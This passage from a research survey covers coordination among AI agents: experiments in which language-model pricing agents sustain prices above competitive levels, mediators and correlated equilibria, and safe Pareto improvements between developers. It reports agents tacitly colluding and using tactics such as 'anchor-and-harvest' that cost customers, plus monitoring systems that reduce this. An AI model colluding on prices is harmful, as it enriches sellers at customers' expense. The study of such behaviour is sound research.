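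Mixing models had no consistent effect. Sellers got 31% of the extra profit on average in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini seemed to raise profits. Gemini and Claude did better together than either did alone, and Gemini and DeepSeek got 73% together, compared with an average of 48% in their single-model markets. Pairing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT seemed to lower profits. These patterns are tentative because none of the seven mixing effects is statistically significant on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

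Lee attributes the pattern to where prices start and when they stop falling. Gemini opens highest, and after about 30 rounds both Gemini and Claude mostly stop reacting, so the price stops changing. The opening price matters less than this explanation suggests. DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average (2.74 versus 2.50), yet DeepSeek's own markets ended at much lower prices. DeepSeek kept adjusting its price and responded to undercutting more often.

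The market with one seller of each model was close to competitive, but this may have been due less to the variety of models than to the erratic GPT seller. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. Lee did not test a mix of the other three models, so it is unclear whether variety alone would protect customers.

### Holding the price up for someone else

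In the market shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek 87% of the extra profit per seller and Gemini 59%. After round 30, Gemini sellers held the price up by cutting their own prices only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut them.

Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Some of these gaps were small. Claude and Gemini tied in 14 of their 20 runs, and in the market with one of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

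The same thing can happen when both sellers use the same model with different prompts. Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 seller a prompt that stressed long-run profit and the other a prompt that mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the second seller charged less and earned more.

An agent can also take both roles. Bichler and colleagues studied a more competitive market, in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. In some pairings, one agent raised its price to the maximum and the other learned to charge slightly less. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win customers before raising it again. The researchers call this "anchor-and-harvest", and it can keep both sellers' prices above cost, though neither price is stable.

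Sellers might try to choose the model that would earn them the extra profit. Suppose two companies each own two of Lee's four shops, and each chooses between Gemini and DeepSeek. The table shows the percentage of the extra profit that each company's shops would get, with the row company's percentage first.

| | Other company uses Gemini | Other company uses DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 72, 72 | 59, 87 |
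| **DeepSeek** | 87, 59 | 24, 24 |

This is a game of Chicken, like the choice between stubborn and adaptive agents in the concert game. Each company wants DeepSeek if the other uses Gemini, and Gemini if the other uses DeepSeek. If both choose DeepSeek, the companies do worst, but customers get 76% of the benefit of competition, compared with 32% when the companies choose different models. Companies may gain less by switching away from Gemini than the averages suggest, because the four runs stuck at 3.00 lowered Gemini's average. In the median all-Gemini run, sellers also got 87%.

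### Which differences lower prices

Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices are fragile when agents differ. In the two-seller market, they paired sellers based on an open DeepSeek model and changed one feature at a time.

| Two sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| One unable to see the other's past prices | 7% |
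| One language model, one trial-and-error program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |

Punishment does not deter a short-sighted seller, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably punish undercutting. Both differences weaken the threat of punishment that keeps the high-price equilibrium stable. A difference in model size need not weaken that threat, and in this case it barely lowered the price, though the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented, then charged slightly less once the smaller one had settled.

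The evidence for fragility is weaker with a more capable model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5 mini, two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. Making one seller short-sighted lowered the average price to 2.00, and hiding one seller's prices from the other lowered it to 2.09. These lower prices were better for the sellers as well as the customers. If both sellers charged the average price, each would earn about 24 per 100 potential customers at 2.31 and 33 at 2.00. Each version was run only five times.

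High prices were also harder to sustain with more sellers, though the effect was smaller than the study reports. Four sellers charged 1.63 on average, which the study reports as 11% above the competitive level, but that figure is based on the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price for four sellers is 1.33, so their average was about 23% above it.

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two AI models acting as companies chose how much of several products to sell, and could raise prices by dividing the products between them. According to Lee's summary, pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

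How a company connects its agent to the market can matter as much as who developed the agent. Bichler and colleagues found that agents competing against copies of themselves kept prices high when they saw the full price history and set a price every round. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and periodically chose a range of prices to draw from at random, moved towards competitive prices. Two companies that buy the same model could therefore have agents that behave very differently.

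Buying agents from different developers does not reliably prevent high prices, and it often changes which seller profits from them. Differences in the agents' patience or information are more likely to lower prices, but companies have little reason to choose an agent that is short-sighted or ignores its rivals.

### Customers outside the game

In Lee's market, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the four sellers' combined profit by 48 per 100 potential customers and costs the customers 66. The customers lose more than the sellers gain partly because the share who buy nothing rises from 2% to 24%.

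If we count only the sellers, the monopoly price payoff-dominates the competitive price and also scores higher on the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare functions. These criteria leave out customers because customers are not players in the game. A developer who tested pricing agents in cross-play and measured only their profits would therefore count the worst result for customers as a success. Training that helps driving agents coordinate with unfamiliar agents could also help pricing agents keep prices high.

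Real markets give some reason for concern. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where a station had a single local competitor, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

Poor coordination between sellers helps customers when it leads them to undercut each other, but not when prices drift upwards. The GPT sellers never settled on a price, and their customers did worse than under a monopoly while the sellers earned less than under competition.

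Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5 mini sellers given this instruction mostly charged close to cost, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. When they added a system that monitored the market and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A regulator that penalised only the seller that raised prices would often miss the one that profited most. In Lee's markets, Gemini did the most to keep prices high but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when paired with either.

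## Mediators and agreements between developers

When agents have learned incompatible rules, someone outside the game can still choose an equilibrium for them, as a city does when it installs traffic lights. Developers can also agree on one before they release their agents.

### Traffic lights and shared coins

Suppose two cars reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait.

| | Go | Wait |
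|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **Wait** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two of the equilibria, one car goes while the other waits, but the drivers have no way to tell who should go. In the only other equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/11. Both then wait in 83% of encounters and crash in just under 1%, and each driver's average payoff is 0.

A traffic light that is green for each road half the time raises the average payoff to 0.5. A driver who sees red knows the other sees green, so going would lose 10, and a driver who sees green knows the other will stop, so waiting would give up 1.

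Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a known probability distribution μ and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every action a that the mediator might recommend and every alternative a′,

Σ_b μ(a, b) [uᵢ(a, b) − uᵢ(a′, b)] ≥ 0

Here b is the partner's recommended action and uᵢ is player i's payoff. The condition means that a player told to choose a, and expecting the partner to obey, cannot do better by choosing a′.

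In the concert game where each friend's favourite is worth 2 and the other concert 1, two friends who randomise separately average 2/3 each. If they instead choose the concert by a fair coin toss that both can see, they always meet and average 1.5 each.

The coin can also be biased. If it sends the friends to Bach with probability p, the row player averages 1 + p and the column player 2 − p, so with p at 0.9 they average 1.9 and 1.1. Both will follow the coin whatever p is. A shared signal therefore prevents miscoordination, but whoever sets its probabilities decides how the friends split the gains.

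### Networks that ignored the mediator

An agent also has to learn to follow the signal. In the second half of the dissertation on training networks to hunt stag, Sampat gave each of two networks a private recommendation along with the payoffs of each coordination game. Networks trained to reduce ordinary regret chose the same action whatever the mediator recommended, even when Sampat made the signal a much larger part of their input or built the networks so that they had to combine it with the payoffs. The success rate rose from 0% to only 43% when training started with games where following the recommendations gave both players higher payoffs than any Nash equilibrium.

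In the unmarked road example, if both cars always keep left, neither could do better by switching sides alone, so training does not push either to change. If the mediator then tells both to keep right, a car that obeyed alone would crash. Each car benefits from following the signal only after the other has started to follow it.

Sampat then replaced ordinary regret with a regret for obeying:

R(s) = max over a′ of [uᵢ(a′, q) − uᵢ(s, q)]

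In this formula, s is the recommended action and q is the partner's expected play, given that player i was told s. Two cars that always keep left now have a regret of 1 whenever the mediator recommends right, because obeying would mean a crash, so ignoring the mediator no longer satisfies the training objective. Unlike the lamp in Cat and Dog, the recommendation also names an action, so networks from separate runs should learn the same meaning for it.

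With this objective, the networks passed the test in 79% of unseen games on average, and between 68% and 90% at individual checks. To pass, both networks had to respond to the signal and give the recommended action the higher probability. This test is fairly lenient. In one example, a network followed one recommendation with a probability of about 0.8 and the other with about 0.6. Two players who obeyed at those rates would match 68% of the time on the first recommendation and 52% on the second.

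The formula may explain why obedience was so weak. It includes the partner's play but not the player's own, so it falls to zero as soon as the partner responds to signals well enough to make obeying worthwhile, even if neither network obeys reliably. The training loss had reached zero by the first check, after 9,000 of 900,000 steps, and the success rate did not climb steadily afterwards. The final networks also received the mediator's probabilities as an extra input, so the new objective may not account for all of the improvement.

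Sampat's mediator recommended the outcome with the largest total payoff, so in the unequal concert game it would recommend Bach every time.

### A mediator for language models

In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues (2026) trained the mediator instead of the players. The players were language models in repeated games, and without a mediator they often settled on equilibria with low welfare. The researchers used reinforcement learning with the players' welfare as the mediator's only reward, and did not design a separate reward for each game. The mediator had no access to the models' internal workings.

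One version of the mediator accounts for how an intervention affects later rounds, while a simpler version considers only the current round. In classic matrix games, the first version produced significantly higher welfare than having no mediator or one that always intervened. It did about as well as middling mediators with hand-written rules, although the best of those did better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The simpler version did worse in social dilemmas but matched the hand-written rules in a pricing game, where each round's result is informative by itself.

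Both versions learned to intervene where the models were failing to coordinate and to leave them alone elsewhere. Removing the content of the far-sighted mediator's messages reduced welfare, but doing the same for the mediator that always intervened made no difference.

A mediator trained with one set of player prompts generalised poorly to others. This seriously limits its use with agents from separate developers, whose prompts the mediator's designer may never see. The pricing game also raises the question of whose welfare counts, since a mediator rewarded only for the sellers' profits would have reason to keep prices high.

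*GT-HarmBench* compared a mediator with other kinds of help across 1,535 games and six models. Without help, the models chose the outcome with the highest total payoff 62% of the time. A mediator raised this by 31 percentage points, and contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models that learned that the other side would swerve often drove straight, which leads to a crash if both sides learn the same thing. A traffic light avoids this by signalling one driver to go and the other to stop.

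A mediator can also serve its own interests. In Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, a mediator that does not know the players' preferences learns them from the outcomes of play, then uses recommendations and payments to steer the players to the correlated equilibrium it likes best. The average payment per round shrinks towards zero over time, so steering other people's agents could become cheap.

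Players may not accept this forever. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that a coordination mechanism works only while participants accept it as legitimate, and that otherwise they resist it, find ways around it or leave. If the coin nearly always sends one friend to the concert they like less, that friend has no reason to disobey it on any one evening but has good reason to ask for a fairer coin.

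### Staying outside

Some mediators act for the players instead of advising them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which each player can delegate its decision to a mediator whose plan is public. In its prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The mediator's plan can be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating.

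Six recent language models always defected in the plain versions of four social dilemmas. Mediators and contracts with payments worked better as remedies than repeated play and reputation. As in most social dilemmas, though, the players did not have to agree on how to share the gains.

In the concert game, the mediator's plan for a player who delegates alone affects whether the other player joins. Suppose the mediator tosses a fair coin when both friends delegate, and sends a friend who delegates alone to that friend's favourite. If the row player has delegated, the column player gets 1.5 on average by joining and at most 1 by staying out. If the mediator instead sent the lone delegator to the other friend's favourite, nobody would spend an evening alone, but the column player would get 2 by staying out.

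The stricter plan does not protect the row player from a partner who commits first. If the column player's agent will go to Stravinsky whatever happens, the row player gets 0 by delegating and 1 by staying out and going to Stravinsky too. The column player then gets 2 instead of 1.5. A mediator can make joining an equilibrium, but principals who choose which agents to send can still gain by committing to stay out, provided the others know about the commitment in time to respond.

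### Clifton's three options

Clifton modelled the release of agents as a game between their principals and suggested that the principals coordinate before playing it. They could build a single agent together, or build separate agents whose strategies form an equilibrium with high welfare, with punishments for any principal that releases a different agent. They could also leave most of the design to each developer and agree only on procedures for the most dangerous encounters.

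Such a procedure would include a welfare function for judging proposals and a penalty for refusing the fairest one. It would also need a way to settle disagreements about facts, such as how likely a threat is to be real. If the agents averaged their stated beliefs, the target of a threat would understate that probability. Clifton therefore suggested that the principals agree on a formula for scoring how well a belief fits the evidence both agents can see. Both agents would then adopt the belief that fits best.

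The researcher Rohin Shah objected that principals who can coordinate this completely could just deploy one agent, or deploy two and specify their beliefs and equilibrium exactly. Shah thinks the problem arises because an agent does not know who its partner is, and that talk of equilibria and priors encourages solutions that depend on ideal reasoning.

Clifton had already pointed out that the principals would still have different goals after agreeing on a welfare function, so their agents would need punishments to keep each principal to the deal. According to the original proposal, building a single agent would avoid this problem, but it was unclear how likely that was, so solutions that need less cooperation were worth having. In reply to Shah's criticism of the theory, Clifton expected working with it to help uncover both practical ways to promote cooperation and problems that might not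 be obvious otherwise. Another participant added that principals may have time to agree on a few rules but not on every situation their agents will meet, and that separate agents avoid a single point of failure.

Shah's objection is strong against the plan to specify every agent in full, because developers would have to agree on nearly as much as if they were building a single agent together. It is weaker against procedures for a few dangerous encounters, because two rival companies could adopt a common rule for threats and keep everything else secret. Developers could also make limited agreements to use the same learning rule, such as other-play, or to put the same text of principles in every agent's prompt.

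Each of the three options requires the principals to choose a welfare function, and they may disagree about it for the same reasons as their agents. The punishments determine whether anyone gains by staying out of the agreement. Shah pointed out that an agent that only maximised welfare would not punish, since punishing lowers welfare, so the agreement would have to provide for punishment separately.

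A single agent may also emerge without any agreement, if one model becomes very popular. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) studies populations in which language models advise many players. Shared advice changes the equilibria only if one model may advise more than one side of the same interaction. In a prisoner's dilemma, the model with more clients advises them to cooperate, while the smaller model advises its clients to defect and gets them higher average payoffs. In coordination games, the larger model does better. Staying out of a common system can therefore be an advantage when cooperation requires a sacrifice, but not when the main task is to match other players' choices.

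### A desert, two armies and a changed game

Principals may not need to agree on an equilibrium or a welfare function. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to agents' instructions that leave nobody worse off, regardless of how the agents would have played under the original instructions. They call these changes safe Pareto improvements.

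In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a trusted agent, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. A country that sends an army takes 5 from one that doesn't. Sending an army is therefore better for each country whatever the other does, and by default both agents send one. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

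Now suppose both countries tell their agents to send no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The table shows the payoffs to the first and second country.

| Who demands the desert | With armies | Without armies, as the agents must value it | Without armies, what the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First country only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
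| Second country only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new game has the same payoffs for the agents as the old one, so they should make the same demands. If those demands would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and all other outcomes stay the same. The countries don't need to predict what their agents will do. If each agent demands with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

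The safe improvement depends on the false value for a clash. If the agents used the countries' real payoffs in the game without armies, demanding would always be better, so both agents would demand and each country would get 1. A country that expected to win the desert by default, for a payoff of 2, would refuse that deal. It can accept the safe improvement because it still gets 2 if it was right.

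The instructions must also be conditional. Each country tells its agent to leave the army at home only if the other country has given the same instruction. Otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and collect 5. If either country declines to give the instruction, both are back in the original game. Each side must be able to read the other's instructions and trust that the agent will follow them, which may be easier with software than with human envoys.

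In some games, one principal can make a safe improvement alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that choose between projects while sharing a resource. One robot has an incentive to steal the resource, so the other guards it, which slows both down. The first robot's principal can forbid stealing and adjust the robot's goals so that the choice of project remains the same game as before. The other robot then doesn't need to guard the resource.

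### Will the agents play the same way?

The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the agents. The first is that they never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that removing such actions does not change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory satisfies the second assumption, since it uses only the structure of the game. People and language models often violate it, as the focal-point experiments showed. A model that is cautious about demanding the desert when that means sending an army may demand it freely when it only has to send a diplomat, even if its instructions give a clash the same value in both cases. Hayler and colleagues' models changed their play when a lamp became a red or blue light. If changing the instructions makes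 an agent hold back a demand it would otherwise have made, its country could get less than before. Developers would therefore have to test whether their agents play equivalent games the same way.

Finding a safe improvement can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete when the agents must choose from the original actions, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the principals can invent new actions and choose the outcome of each combination.

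Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) develop this idea in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. The agents write down tokens, such as "dare" or "swerve", and the principals commit in advance to a real outcome for each pair of tokens. In one version of Chicken, each driver gets -9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. Every outcome except the crash totals 6, so payments between the two principals alone cannot produce a safe improvement.

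An outside investor can make the principals better off without changing the agents' incentives. If both agents write "dare", the principals avoid the crash by choosing an outcome worth 6 in total, and pay the investor 24. This leaves each principal with −9, the same as a crash, so the agents face the same choice as before. In return, the investor pays the principals a fixed price at the start. If each agent dares with probability 1/6, as in the equilibrium where both randomise, the investor's claim is worth 24/36, or 2/3. At that price, each principal gains 1/3 whatever the agents do. The agents must not learn the price before they play, because they could infer from it how likely the investor thinks they are to both dare.

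### Who gains, and who joins

A safe improvement does not correct an unfair equilibrium. If one country's agent always wins the desert, it will still win under the new instructions. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, counts this as an advantage because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair and neither gives up bargaining power. But it also gives the weaker party a reason to want more than a safe improvement.

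The improvement can also be one-sided. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a second version of Chicken, in which the first driver gets 6 for daring alone and the second gets 5. The best safe improvement they can make with payments between the principals raises the first driver's payoff in every case except when that driver dares alone, and never raises the second driver's. In other games many safe improvements are possible, and each principal may insist on a different one. In their tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements more common and more valuable, but also made it harder to agree on which to use. The principals then face the equilibrium selection problem again, but if they fail to agree they lose only the improvement, since the agents can still play the original game.

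*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to cases where an outsider decides which game the agents will play. The outsider can compare two games without predicting which equilibrium the agents would reach in either. However, the outsider may be looking for a change that is safe only for one player, or only for the outsider, rather than for everyone.

Principals may also hesitate to join because the other side might then demand more. If a clash no longer leads to war, a country risks less by telling its agent to demand more. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that would demand 50% of a resource if it knew that conflict would be damaging, but demands 60% because it expects a safe improvement to soften the conflict. The other side could then be worse off than if nobody had thought of the safe improvement. One remedy is for each party to join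 only if the other's demands would have been the same without its participation.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that run as programs and can read one another's code. The programs first bargain as usual, then replace a bad result with one that is better for both, provided both are willing to renegotiate. Under certain conditions, each principal prefers to use such a program, and nobody ends up worse off than if they had conceded everything the other side demanded. But the principals must commit at the same time and be able to check what the other's program would have done in other circumstances. They must also not expect that anyone who refuses to take part will bargain harder against those who do. DiGiovanni's agenda treats all of these requirements as open problems.

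*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) replaces some advance checks with promises that the other side can verify afterwards, such as a promise to disarm. This would suit companies that don't want to show each other their code, as long as a company that breaks a promise loses enough when the breach is discovered.

These ideas are not yet an industry standard for agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes a February workshop on what AI companies could do to make safe improvements more likely, and first tests of whether models make commitments that would rule such improvements out. The group says its very limited capacity is slowing the work. DiGiovanni wants companies at least to avoid preventing these improvements by accident. For example, a strict ban on an AI changing its own goals could stop it from treating a harmless clash as if it were a war, the step that made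 the bargain over the desert possible.
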